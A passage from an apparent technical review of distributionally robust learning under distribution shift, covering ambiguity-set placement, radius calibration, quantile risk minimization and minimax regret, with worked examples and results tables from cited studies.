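If the expected shift occurs, a model trained with a narrow targeted set has a loss of 3, the lowest possible without any shift. If no shift occurs, the same model has a loss of 28. Widening the set to τ = 5 removes nearly all of this danger, but also nearly all of the benefit. Oberst and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations, where the targeted method did best under the expected shift but worse than the others on the training distribution.

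They also predicted air pollution in five Chinese cities from the weather, training on three seasons and testing on the fourth. Temperature was the anchor, and the targeted method received the mean and variance of the test season's temperatures. Cross-validation chose ordinary least squares over anchor regression in 11 of the 20 combinations of city and season, and the table covers the other nine.

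| Method | Mean squared error | Cases better than least squares | Largest increase over least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.537 | – | – |
| Anchor regression | 0.531 | 6 | 0.006 |
| Targeted anchor regression | 0.525 | 8 | 0.001 |
| Least squares with the season's mean temperature | 0.569 | 4 | 0.150 |

The last method assumes that the test season's temperature always equals its mean, which corresponds to τ = 0 in the example. It had the highest error of the four methods, even though the mean was correct. The targeted method used the mean but also allowed for variation around it, and it gained a little on average with almost no risk.

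### The closest distribution that fits the facts

Sometimes the learner knows a fact about the target but has no anchor variable. The method of Sutter and colleagues starts from all distributions that agree with the fact and picks the one closest to the source. Closeness here means the KL divergence, and the rule is called the principle of minimum discriminating information:

$$P^{f} = \arg\min_{Q\in\Pi}\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_S),\qquad \Pi=\{Q:\mathbb{E}_Q[\psi]\in E\}.$$

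In their heart-disease example, ψ is a patient's age and E is the range from 40 to 45. The solution multiplies each training patient's weight by a factor that changes exponentially with age. Suppose 20% of the training patients are 30 years old, 30% are 50 and 50% are 70, which gives a mean age of 56. The closest distribution with a mean of at most 45 has shares of about 47%, 31% and 22% for these ages.

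A KL ball around the training data needs a radius of 0.23 to reach this distribution. That ball also contains a population already known to be wrong, with 83% of people aged 70 and a mean age of 65. The learner can instead center the ball on the adjusted training data. If the adjusted distribution is the true target, the probability that the model's real loss exceeds the worst case over this ball falls roughly like $e^{-rN}$, where r is the radius and N is the number of patients. Among methods with the same guarantee, this one gives the lowest upper bound on the loss as N grows.

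A theorem about large samples supports choosing the closest distribution. If a large sample from the source happened to have a mean age between 40 and 45, a patient drawn at random from it would approximately follow that distribution. This is a good argument if the target differs from the source only by such an accident of sampling, but a weaker one if the difference has another cause, such as a different health system.

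In a test on 303 real patients, Sutter and colleagues trained the method on only 20 of them, a sample in which men over 60 were heavily over-represented. With a well-chosen radius, it misclassified about as many patients as a logistic regression fitted to all 303. However, the method also had nearly exact averages for every variable in the full data set, including the share of people with heart disease.

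### A small set in the wrong place

Every method in this section relies on its information to place the set, and if that information is wrong, a small set may not contain the target. Suppose the robot's shortcut is open 80% of the time in the source and only half the time in the target, but an engineer wrongly states that the two differ by at most 5 percentage points. However many target observations the robot collects, its estimate cannot fall below 75%. A set of radius 0.1 around that estimate covers 65% to 85%. The robot expects the shortcut to be worth at least 6.5 and takes it, but it is worth only 5, less than the long way round. A ball of radius 0.4 around the source would have led to the right choice, and so would the target observations without the engineer's limit.

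This is the over-aggressive error again, and more data does not correct it. Awad and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to the true dynamics only if the limits allow those dynamics. In their experiments they took the limits from the true target, so the results do not measure the harm from wrong limits.

A calculation in Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026), in *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization*, makes it possible to put a number on this harm in a simple case. The task is to estimate the target mean by combining a source average, with variance $v_S$, and a target average, with variance $v_T$. If the two true means differ by at most Δ, the best worst-case weight on the target average is

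$$\frac{v_S+\Delta^2}{v_T+v_S+\Delta^2}.$$

With 10,000 source observations and 25 target observations, all with variance 1, setting Δ to 0.1 gives the target average a weight of only 20%. If the means differ by no more than 0.1, the expected squared error is at most 0.008, compared with 0.04 for the target average alone. But if they differ by 0.5, the error is 0.16, four times that of the target average alone.

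An assumed shift can also look like an improvement when it doesn't match the target. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues built ranges meant to contain the cost c 80% of the time in the target. They adjusted the width of these ranges on source data, weighting each example by how much more common its inputs were in the target. They estimated the weights with a classifier trained to tell source inputs from target inputs, and compared the resulting ranges with those from equal weights, which in effect assume no shift.

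| Number of inputs | Coverage with equal weights | Coverage with estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

With equal weights, the learner chose the cautious answer x = 0 less often, but only because its ranges were too narrow. Ranking the methods by how rarely they chose x = 0 would therefore have favoured equal weighting, even though it did not meet its guarantee.

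Correct but incomplete information can lead to the same error. A population with 60% of people aged 30, 5% aged 50 and 35% aged 70 also has a mean age of 45. Its KL divergence from the adjusted distribution in the heart-disease illustration is about 0.34, so a ball of radius 0.01 around that distribution would not contain it. Reweighting by age also does not correct for a change in the risk of disease at a given age.

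Often nobody can check in advance whether the set contains the target. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar use the overlap of two balls, one around the source and one around a distribution that combines the target's inputs with the source's labelling relationship. They state that one cannot verify from unlabelled target data whether the target lies in this overlap. *Distributionally Robust Transfer Learning with Structurally Missing Covariates* (2026) has a similar difficulty. It allows a shift only in the conditional distribution of the variables missing from the target data given the recorded ones, and relies on a stability assumption that no one can test without the missing variables.

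A few labelled target examples make some checking possible. *Guided Uncertainty-Aware Robust Domain Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and Cai, 2026) updates clinical prediction models with a small number of labelled patient records per year. The method considers mixtures of the model fitted to the current target and models from other hospitals or earlier years. Among the mixtures close to the current target model, it picks the one with the least estimation error. When predicting rheumatoid arthritis activity, the updated models stayed accurate for several years, while models fitted only to the current target's labels deteriorated sharply. Even a set centred on today's target may not contain next year's, so the learner still has to decide how far from the current model a mixture may be.

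## Estimating the size of the shift from data

Even a well-placed ambiguity set needs a radius. The main methods for choosing the radius require different data, and each method's data limit which shifts the radius can reflect.

| Method | Data needed | Differences the radius reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality | A source sample and an assumption about its tails | Sampling error |
| Cross-validation | Held-out source data | Sampling error |
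| Leaving out whole environments | Several source environments | Shifts between those environments |
| Calibration on past tasks | Many past tasks with measured errors | Errors like those in the past tasks |
| Worst-covered subsets | One varied source sample | Differences between parts of the source |
| Measured covariate shift | Source data and unlabelled target inputs | Conditional shifts of similar size to the covariate shift |

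### Concentration inequalities in high dimension

A concentration inequality bounds how far a sample is likely to be from the distribution that produced it. For n examples in d dimensions, light tails and a permitted failure rate β, Guo gives the standard Wasserstein radius

$$r_n=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max(d,2)},$$

provided n is large enough to make this at most 1. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and the tails, and learners rarely know them. The table below is an illustration that sets both to 1 and β to 0.05.

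| Dimension | Radius with 10,000 examples | Examples needed for a radius of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 300 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 300,000 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 30 billion |
| 50 | 0.85 | 3 × 10⁵⁰ |

Suppose the data are ten medical readings, each scaled from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.44 then allows a target in which one reading has moved by 44% of its range for every patient. Because the formula covers only sampling error, the learner would guard against shifts this large even if the target were identical to the source.

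In ten dimensions, 10,000 points spread over a unit cube are typically about 0.4 apart, since 10,000 to the power −1/10 is about 0.4. Turning the sample into the smooth distribution it came from means moving probability across those gaps. Even with better constants, then, any ball around the sample that contains the true distribution must have a radius of about that size.

The ball may not have to contain the true distribution. Often the learner only needs the real loss of its decision to stay below the worst-case loss that DRO computes. Guo proves that the radius needed for this is never larger than the radius needed to contain the true distribution, and can be smaller. In 4,000 simulated portfolio problems, Guo set one radius with the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by redrawing from the sample. By an approximate distance measure, the resulting balls never contained the true distribution,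 yet the estimated real loss was below the worst-case loss every time. But a radius chosen this way suits only the decision problem it was chosen for.

### Held-out data and left-out environments

Cross-validation avoids the unknown constants. The learner tries several radii and keeps the one with the lowest loss on held-out source data. But, as in the two-group example, cross-validation on a random split of the source data gives the same radius however far the target has moved.

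*Robust Validation* (2020) measured how misleading a random split can be. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues studied prediction sets, sets of possible outcomes meant to contain the true one with a stated probability. They adjusted the sets on held-out images from two standard collections, then tested them on newer images that other researchers had gathered by closely following the original procedures.

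| Images | Intended coverage | Coverage on the new images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 88% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 80% |

On both collections, the sets missed the true label at least twice as often as intended.

A learner with data from several environments, such as hospitals, can leave out each one in turn, train on the others and test on the one left out. This measures real shifts, but only one per environment. If the environments and the target are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, then with nine environments the target has a one in ten chance of being the most extreme of the ten. Even a radius that covers the largest observed shift would therefore guarantee only 90% coverage, and guaranteeing 95% would require 19 environments. In the intensive care study described earlier, leaving out one database at a time gave values of γ that were too small for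 the most dissimilar hospitals.

### Calibrating the radius on past tasks

Guo's main method uses the same ranking argument but adjusts the radius to each task. A task might be to order stock for one product from a small sample of past demand. The centre of the ball can be the sample itself or a distribution that a model predicts from it. The method, called split-conformal calibration, has five steps:

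1. For many past tasks, record the true distance R between the centre and the real distribution, along with features Z such as the sample size and the volatility of the data.
2. Use some of these tasks to train a model f that predicts R from Z.
3. On each of the T remaining tasks, compute the shortfall S = R − f(Z), which is positive if the model predicted too small a distance.
4. Sort the shortfalls and take the one at position k = ⌈(T + 1)(1 − β)⌉, counting from the smallest. Call it q.
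5. For a new task, use the radius max(0, f(Z) + q).

With 99 calibration tasks and a 95% target, k is 95. If the 95th smallest shortfall is 0.8 and the model predicts a distance of 3, the radius is 3.8. If the new task is exchangeable with the calibration tasks, its shortfall is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the ball contains the true distribution with a probability of at least 95%. This holds however poor the model f is, although a poor model makes the radius larger.

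The first step is the hardest in practice because it requires the real distribution of every past task, which is available in simulations but not in most applications. Guo shows that a substitute for R also works, but with a weaker guarantee. If the substitute has a 2% chance of being smaller than the true distance, the guarantee falls from 95% to 93%.

The guarantee also holds only on average over tasks. In Guo's newsvendor tasks, average coverage was close to the 95% target, but it ranged from 84.4% to 98.3% across 25 combinations of demand distribution and sample size. Several combinations with small samples and contaminated demand fell clearly short of the target, so a seller who always faces such conditions gets less protection than the average.

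Calibration made little difference to coverage in the newsvendor tasks but raised it from 80.9% to 95.3% in the portfolio problems. A fixed radius eight times as large covered every case. The portfolio figures use an approximate Wasserstein distance, which differed from the exact value by about 25% on average in a small check.

### When the new task is unlike the old ones

In another simulation, Guo deliberately broke exchangeability, with 1,000 tasks in each of four conditions. One version of the ball was centred on the raw data, and a second on the output of a neural network that also used side information about the task. A third added a safety margin to the second's radius. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each ball contained the true distribution, by a similar approximate measure.

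| Condition | Raw data | Network | Network with safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side information within the training range | 95.3 | 94.7 | 99.1 |
| Below the training range | 95.5 | 91.0 | 97.6 |
| Above the training range | 95.5 | 76.2 | 95.6 |
| Predictive model deliberately misspecified | 68.9 | 19.4 | 33.2 |

The calibrated radius worked for the network only when new tasks resembled the calibration tasks. The network also led to worse decisions than the raw data did, with mean regret about 10% higher. Side information can allow a smaller set, but here it moved the set away from the target.

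When tasks arrive in sequence, the learner can correct the radius as it goes. Guo's sequential test draws on methods that Gibbs, Candès and others developed for drifting data. A simplified rule of this kind sets $m_t=1$ if the ball at time t misses the true distribution and $m_t=0$ otherwise, and then updates the radius:

$$r_{t+1}=r_t+\eta\,(m_t-0.05).$$

Each miss raises the radius by 0.95η, and each success lowers it by 0.05η. Adding up the updates over n steps gives

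$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n} m_t = 0.05+\frac{r_{n+1}-r_1}{\eta\,n}.$$

As long as the radius stays bounded, the share of misses approaches 5% even if the data are not exchangeable. But the misses can cluster after a sudden change, when protection matters most.

Guo's test had 1,500 time points, with one abrupt change and some gradual ones. One of the methods compared was exponential weighting, which gives recent observations more weight in setting the radius.

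| Method | Times covered | Observations needed to recover after the abrupt change |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive radius | 94.867% | 123 |
| Exponential weighting | 94.667% | 292 |
| Radius calibrated once | 59.333% | No recovery |

The first two methods differ by only three misses out of 1,500, but one took more than twice as long to recover. Average coverage is therefore a poor guide to how long a learner remains over-aggressive after a shift. These figures come from a single simulated sequence, and another could give a different gap. Both methods also react only after errors begin, so they cannot protect the first decisions in a new domain.

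### Better coverage without better decisions

Calibration improved coverage in several of Guo's tests but did not reliably lower regret. It could not lower regret in the newsvendor problem, because the radius never changes the order quantity. In the portfolio problems, mean regret was the same to eight decimal places for the uncalibrated, calibrated and fixed radii, even though the fixed radius was more than eight times the uncalibrated one.

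A test on market data from December 2007 to December 2025 had similar results. Guo chose portfolios from 49 American industries or ten exchange-traded funds and rebalanced them monthly. Coverage in the table is the share of the 216 rebalancing dates on which the ball contained the returns that followed, which are a noisy substitute for the true distribution. Returns and volatility are annual, after trading costs.

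| Assets | Method | Coverage | Return | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industries | Predicted radius | 77.3% | 10.39% | 20.13% |
| | With safety margin | 94.0% | 10.38% | 20.83% |
| | Equal weights | – | 10.25% | 20.96% |
| Funds | Predicted radius | 80.6% | 5.06% | 8.34% |
| | With safety margin | 95.4% | 5.46% | 9.36% |
| | Equal weights | – | 5.44% | 9.39% |

The safety margin mostly moved the portfolios towards equal weights. With the distance used here, the worst-case penalty is proportional to the radius times the largest holding, so a learner who assumes a larger shift spreads the money more evenly. The small differences in return are well within statistical uncertainty. Split-conformal calibration was of no use in this test because there were only 12 past tasks. For 95% coverage, the fourth step requires the 13th smallest shortfall, but there are only 12, so the radius is infinite.

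Guo's bound on expected regret helps to explain why coverage is the wrong thing to maximize. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, B the largest possible regret and η now the probability that the ball misses the true distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}]\le 2L\,\mathbb{E}[r]+B\,\eta.$$

A larger radius raises the first term of the bound and lowers the second. In the newsvendor tasks, where L is 4, switching from the calibrated radius to the fixed one raises the average radius from about 10 to 27 and lowers η from 4.5% to 0.9%. That switch would tighten the bound only if B were above about 3,700, but the mean regret was 1.22. The bound is loose, and it gives no reason to choose 95% coverage over 80% or 99%.

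### Using target outcomes to correct the set

If the learner has some labelled outcomes from the target, it can use them to correct the centre and shape of the set before choosing a radius. In *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026) start from a fixed model that predicts a full distribution for a single number, such as demand or the length of a power cut. For each held-out outcome, they find its probability level, which is the share of the predicted distribution below it. If the model is right, these levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

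Let F be the model's cumulative distribution function in a given context, and G(u) the real share of outcomes with a level of at most u. The method moves every predicted outcome y to

$$T(y)=F^{-1}\big(G^{-1}(F(y))\big).$$

Suppose the model's median is 100 and its 70% quantile is 120, but half of the real outcomes exceed 120. Then G(0.7) = 0.5, and the method moves the median from 100 to 120. Applying T to every distribution in the ball moves the centre and changes which departures from it count as large.

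For outcomes within a range of width D, Zhou and colleagues prove that a radius of

$$D\left[e_n+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\alpha)}{2m}}\right]$$

contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α. Here $e_n$ bounds the error in the estimate of G, and m is the number of scenarios that represent the model's prediction. For power cuts capped at 48 hours, with α = 0.1, m = 1,000 and $e_n$ = 0.05, the radius is about 4.5 hours.

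If the model has the wrong form, retraining it on the new data leaves an error that more data cannot remove, and the radius can never fall below that error. A similar limit may explain one of Guo's results. As the sample grew from 20 to 500, the average error of a single fitted Gaussian fell only from 9.2 to 7.1, while that of a mixture of Gaussians fell from 6.9 to 1.5.

Because the outcome is a single number, the formula for the radius has no $n^{-1/d}$ term for it, but the dimension of the context still matters. One estimator pools data from similar contexts, and its error shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/(2+d)}$ with d context variables. Halving the error takes about eight times as much data with one variable and 4,096 times as much with ten.

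In simulations, Zhou and colleagues tested different radii on 50 batches of ten outcomes from the target. They chose the smallest radius at which the average loss stayed below the worst-case bound in at least 90% of the batches. Their method had lower regret than retraining when the model had the wrong variance or shape, or omitted a rare group of high outcomes. When only the mean had shifted, retraining became competitive with enough data.

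They also applied the method to power cuts in Indianapolis, with monthly decisions from 2017 to 2024. Each month, a feedback rule rescaled the radius based on coverage over the previous 12 months, with a target of 90%. Coverage of 80% raised the multiplier by 1, while coverage of 100% lowered it by only 0.11. For most of the period, regret was lower and steadier than with a fixed or retrained model.

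These gains are consistent with Guo's results, because Zhou and colleagues changed the centre and shape of the set as well as its size. In their simulation with rare high outcomes, the full method did substantially better than an ordinary ball around the corrected centre, so the shape mattered there too.

### Differences within the source

Without target outcomes, a learner can still look for variation within the source data. Cauchois and colleagues reason that future data may differ from the source as much as parts of the source differ from one another. If 95% prediction intervals cover 99% of young patients but only 88% of old patients, a shift towards old patients would lower coverage. The learner can widen the intervals until they cover 95% of them.

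Cauchois and colleagues' procedure searches for such groups automatically. It draws many random directions in the input space and finds the slice of data along each one with the worst coverage, ignoring slices that contain less than a set share of the data, such as a third. It then widens the prediction sets until they reach 95% coverage on the worst slice in most directions. A faster version uses regression to find the direction in which the model's errors grow most.

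The amount of widening corresponds to a radius ρ. By the chi-squared formula given earlier, a set that misses a share e of source outcomes misses at most $e+\sqrt{\rho\,e(1-e)}$ of target outcomes. This formula gives the effects of assuming too little or too much shift. The table assumes normally distributed prediction errors and a true shift of 0.5.

| Assumed ρ | Source coverage needed for 95% in the worst case | Interval half-width, in standard deviations | Worst-case coverage if the true ρ is 0.5 |
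|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 1.96 | 79.6% |
| 0.01 | 96.8% | 2.14 | 84.3% |
| 0.1 | 98.6% | 2.47 | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 2.86 | 95.0% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 3.05 | 96.4% |

Assuming twice the true radius widens the intervals by only about 7%, while assuming no shift can quadruple the miss rate. The intervals would widen more if the errors had heavier tails.

On the newer CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the widened prediction sets contained the true label more often than the standard ones, without being much larger. The gain was similar for all three versions of the procedure, which used random directions, regression and classification. This is encouraging because the new images probably did not differ from the old ones along any of the directions the procedures considered.

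In another test, on nine regression data sets, Cauchois and colleagues fixed ρ at 0.01 and shifted the inputs along their main direction of variation. On five data sets, the measured shift was larger than assumed (0.02 to 0.05 on four and 3.65 on the fifth), but average coverage stayed above 95%. The shift that occurs is seldom the worst case in the ball, so a radius that is too small may still protect the learner. Cauchois and colleagues describe their method of estimating the shift as heuristic. If the source sample contains no old patients, it cannot be used to anticipate a shift toward them.

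### Predicting the unseen shift from the visible one

Unlabelled target data show how far the inputs have shifted, but not how far the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, asked whether the shift in inputs can be used to predict the change in that relationship. They used two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, with 680 studies at 65 sites covering 25 hypotheses. For every pair of sites, they used the full data from one site and the characteristics of participants at the other, such as age, gender and political ideology, to predict the effect at the second site. They then compared the prediction with the effect measured at that second site.

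Intervals that adjusted only for the participants' characteristics covered less than the intended 95% of the measured effects, and sometimes less than intervals that ignored the shift altogether. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which such characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

They then compared the sizes of the two shifts. Let φ be a number computed for each participant so that its average is the treatment effect, and $\varphi_S(X)$ its expected value at the source site given the participant's characteristics. With L characteristics, the two measures are

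$$t_{Y|X}=\frac{\big|\mathbb{E}_T[\varphi-\varphi_S(X)]\big|}{\mathrm{sd}_S(\varphi-\varphi_S(X))},\qquad t_X=\sqrt{\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_T[X_\ell]-\mathbb{E}_S[X_\ell]}{\mathrm{sd}_S(X_\ell)}\right)^2}.$$

The measures of covariate shift and conditional shift both express a change in units of ordinary variation at the source. On this scale, the conditional shift was usually smaller than the covariate shift, and pairs of sites with a larger covariate shift tended to have a larger conditional shift too. Measures without this scaling either did not show the pattern or gave much wider intervals.

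The finding leads to a simple interval. Suppose two sites differ by 0.3 standard deviations in age and 0.1 in ideology, so $t_X$ is 0.22. If the effect predicted after adjustment is 1.5 and the standard deviation in the first denominator is 2, the interval is 1.5 ± 0.22 × 2, or about 1.05 to 1.95. Such intervals reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Worst-case intervals from a KL ball also reached it but were much wider, even though Jin and colleagues set the ball's radius from data. With results for other hypotheses from the same sites, they could estimate the usual ratio of the two shifts instead of assuming a limit of 1. The intervals were then almost as short as those based on the true ratios.

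A conditional shift that is small on this scale can still cause most of a drop in performance, so this is consistent with the census and bank records discussed earlier, where conditional shift caused most of the drops. Suppose φ has a standard deviation of 1 and the characteristics explain only 4% of its variance. The explained part then has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the rest has one of about 0.98. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations in each part changes the effect by 0.04 through the characteristics and by about 0.20 through everything else.

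Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, unrelated causes raise or lower the probability of different kinds of participant. The resulting shift has no preferred direction, so the measured characteristics provide a fair sample of it. The conditional shift tends to be somewhat smaller because the experimenters keep one source of variation, the assignment of treatments, the same at every site.

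Part of the agreement between the two measures may come from sampling error, which affects both. One of the projects had about 175 participants per site for a typical hypothesis. At that size, $t_X$ would typically be about 0.11 even between identical populations. But intervals that allowed only for sampling error covered too few of the measured effects, so there were also real shifts.

The laboratories were also trying to repeat the same experiment, so the shifts between them were mostly accidental. Jin and colleagues do not expect the pattern to hold if one study recruits university students and the next recruits only middle-aged people. The age gap then comes from the recruitment plan, and its size may have little to do with how differently the two groups respond to the treatment.

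## Planning for most domains rather than the worst one

A worst-case learner chooses its model for the worst distribution in the ambiguity set, even if that distribution almost never occurs. A learner can also keep a wide set but change the criterion. Robust satisficing, for example, fixes an acceptable loss. Other methods ignore the few worst domains, subtract the loss that no model could avoid, or give the worst case only part of the weight.

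### Quantile risk minimization

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat domains, such as hospitals, as random draws from a distribution $\mathcal Q$. A model f has an expected loss $R^e(f)$ in each domain e, so its losses form a distribution too. Quantile risk minimization (QRM) minimizes a quantile of that distribution:

$$\min_{f,\,t}\ t\quad\text{such that}\quad \Pr_{e\sim\mathcal Q}\big[R^e(f)\le t\big]\ge\alpha.$$

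With α = 0.9, the learner looks for the model that keeps its loss below the lowest possible limit in 90% of domains. Setting α to 0.5 minimizes the loss in the median domain, and setting it to 1 minimizes the loss in the worst domain.

In the two-group example from the first section, model A beats model B wherever group 2 makes up less than 25% of the domain. Suppose 93% of domains meet this condition. QRM then picks A if α is 0.9 and B if α is 0.95. A worst-case learner picks B however rare the domains that favor B are.

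A quantile does not depend on how large the losses above it are. If group 2 makes up 10% of the population in 95% of domains and all of it in the rest, the 0.9-quantile of A's loss is 0.18, even though A's loss is 0.9 in the other 5% of domains. CVaR, which Londschien uses in anchor regression, is the average loss over the worst domains. Over the worst tenth, A's average loss is 0.54 and B's is 0.30, so a learner using CVaR picks B.

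### Estimating the quantile from a few domains

With ten training domains, the plain empirical quantile for any α above 0.9 is just the largest of the ten losses, as if no new domain could be worse. Eastwood and colleagues therefore smooth the distribution of losses, which gives it a tail beyond the largest one. Their simplest estimate assumes a Gaussian distribution and minimizes

$$\hat\mu_f+\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\hat\sigma_f,$$

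where $\hat\mu_f$ and $\hat\sigma_f$ are the mean and standard deviation of the model's losses over the training domains, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose one model's losses have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and another's have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The learner prefers the first model for α below about 0.89 and the second above that.

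Their default estimate places a small Gaussian curve on each training loss and adds the curves up. With ten domains, the usual rule for setting the width makes each curve about two thirds as wide as the standard deviation of the losses. Other rules give heavier or lighter tails, so choosing a rule means assuming something about how bad unseen domains can be.

Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the numbers of domains and of examples per domain grow. An inequality used in their proof implies that, for a model fixed in advance, 243 domains are enough to estimate the share of domains where its loss is below any given value to within about 9 percentage points with 95% confidence, while ten domains give an estimate only to within 43 points. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that with few domains, α still controls how cautious the model is but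 no longer has a precise meaning as a probability.

### What happens as α approaches 1

In the Gaussian formula, the weight on the standard deviation grows without limit as α approaches 1. If some allowed model has the same loss in every training domain, training eventually yields such a model. Eastwood and colleagues prove this and show that the result is the causal model if the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus noise, the causal model has the same squared error in every domain, and the domains differ enough to rule out every other model.

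One of their simulations has an input $X_1$ that causes Y and an input $X_2$ that is an effect of Y:

$$X_1=N_1,\qquad Y=X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2=Y+N_2.$$

$N_1$ has variance 1 and $N_Y$ has variance 2 in every domain, but the standard deviation σ of $N_2$ varies between domains. In most domains $X_2$ predicts Y better than $X_1$ does, but it becomes useless when σ is large. A model with coefficients 1 − b on $X_1$ and b on $X_2$ has a loss of $2(1-b)^2+b^2\sigma^2$. This rises with σ, so the α-quantile of the loss is the loss at $\sigma_\alpha$, the α-quantile of σ, and the b that minimizes it is $2/(2+\sigma_\alpha^2)$. The values in the table are for log σ normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5.

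| α | σ at that quantile | Coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Loss in the median domain | Loss at the 99% quantile of σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.67 | 4.77 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.64, 0.36 | 0.95 | 2.13 |
| 0.99 | 3.2 | 0.84, 0.16 | 1.43 | 1.67 |
| → 1 | → ∞ | 1, 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Choosing α here amounts to choosing the largest σ to prepare for, so α acts as a radius expressed as a frequency. The last row is the causal model, whose loss in the median domain is three times that of the α = 0.5 model. Eastwood and colleagues trained on 1,000 simulated domains and found the same movement towards the causal coefficients. At each quantile they examined, the model trained with the matching α had the lowest loss.

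### Experiments with QRM

ColoredMNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the class correctly 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. Shape predicts it correctly 75% of the time in all three. Group DRO minimizes the loss in the worse training domain, but it still relies on colour because colour is more accurate than shape even there. In the experiments, group DRO reached a test accuracy of 29.0%, ERM 27.9% and QRM 71.4%. A model trained on grey digits reached 72.1%.

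The values of α in this test ran from $1-e^{-100}$ to $1-e^{-1000}$, which puts a weight of roughly 14 to 45 on the standard deviation. Two training domains are too few to support a probability so close to 1, and the test domain is not drawn from the same distribution as the training domains, so α was a penalty weight here rather than a probability. Eastwood and colleagues also selected α using data from the test domain, as is standard for this benchmark, so the result doesn't show that a learner could have found a suitable value beforehand.

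iWildCam is a better test of α as a probability. It contains wildlife photographs from 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. The table gives the average and three quantiles of the loss across the test cameras.

| Method | Mean | 50% | 90% | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| QRM, α = 0.25 | 2.03 | 2.70 | 3.48 | 5.26 |
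| QRM, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| QRM, α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 2.35 | 5.45 |
| QRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| QRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

QRM with α = 0.9 had a lower loss than ERM on average and at the high quantiles, and group DRO did worse than ERM even on the worst camera. But α matched the test quantile only loosely. Only the models trained with α = 0.9 and 0.99 were the best of the five at their own quantile, and α = 0.9 also gave the lowest median loss. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the test cameras may be harder than the training ones. If so, a high α would help even at the median, and α would overstate the real chance of success.

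The more cautious models did worse than ERM on data like the training data. The macro F1 score, which gives every species equal weight, was 49.8 for ERM, 48.6 for α = 0.9 and 45.9 for α = 0.99. On the new cameras, ERM scored 30.6, the α = 0.9 model 32.9 and the α = 0.99 model 30.8, so the most cautious of these models barely improved on ERM by this measure.

The other large test used a collection of molecules with 44,930 training domains. QRM with α = 0.99 cut the highest loss in any test domain from 16.04 to 7.16, while the average loss rose only from 0.051 to 0.053. A domain contains fewer than four molecules on average, so the highest loss may come from one or two confident mistakes. The published group DRO quantiles for this test are identical to those for iWildCam, apparently because of a copying error, so they cannot be used for comparison. On five image collections with four or six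 domains each, QRM averaged 64.1% accuracy and ERM 63.3%. When the settings were selected on the test domain, QRM averaged 65.1% and ERM 65.0%.

These results are from 2022, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats them with the same numbers. Londschien's 2026 test on taxi fares supports the broader idea of planning for a share of domains, but it used CVaR and penalized only the mean residuals.

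### Regret instead of loss

Both QRM and the worst-case rule rank domains by loss, so a domain can dominate the choice merely because its outcomes are noisy. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimizing the largest target regret instead:

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \Big[R_P(f)-\min_{g}R_P(g)\Big].$$

Suppose a learner must predict a single constant c under squared loss. In domain A the outcome has mean 0 and variance 4, and in domain B the outcome is always 2. The losses are $4+c^2$ and $(2-c)^2$. The best constant for A still has a loss of 4, while the best for B has a loss of 0, so the regrets are $c^2$ and $(2-c)^2$.

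| Prediction | Loss in A | Loss in B | Regret in A | Regret in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| c = 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c = 2 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The worst-case rule picks c = 0, since any other value raises the loss above 4 in one of the domains. Minimax regret picks c = 1. If A's noise variance is v, between 0 and 4, the worst-case rule picks c = 1 − v/4, which moves towards A as A becomes less predictable, even though no choice of c can reduce the noise. Minimax regret picks c = 1 for every v.

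In *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) show that this holds for regression more generally. If the allowed models include the best predictor for each domain, minimizing the largest regret gives the same model as minimizing the largest squared error with the noise removed. They also prove that a model's regret on any mixture of the training domains never exceeds its largest regret on a single training domain. Its regret can be higher on a target outside those mixtures.

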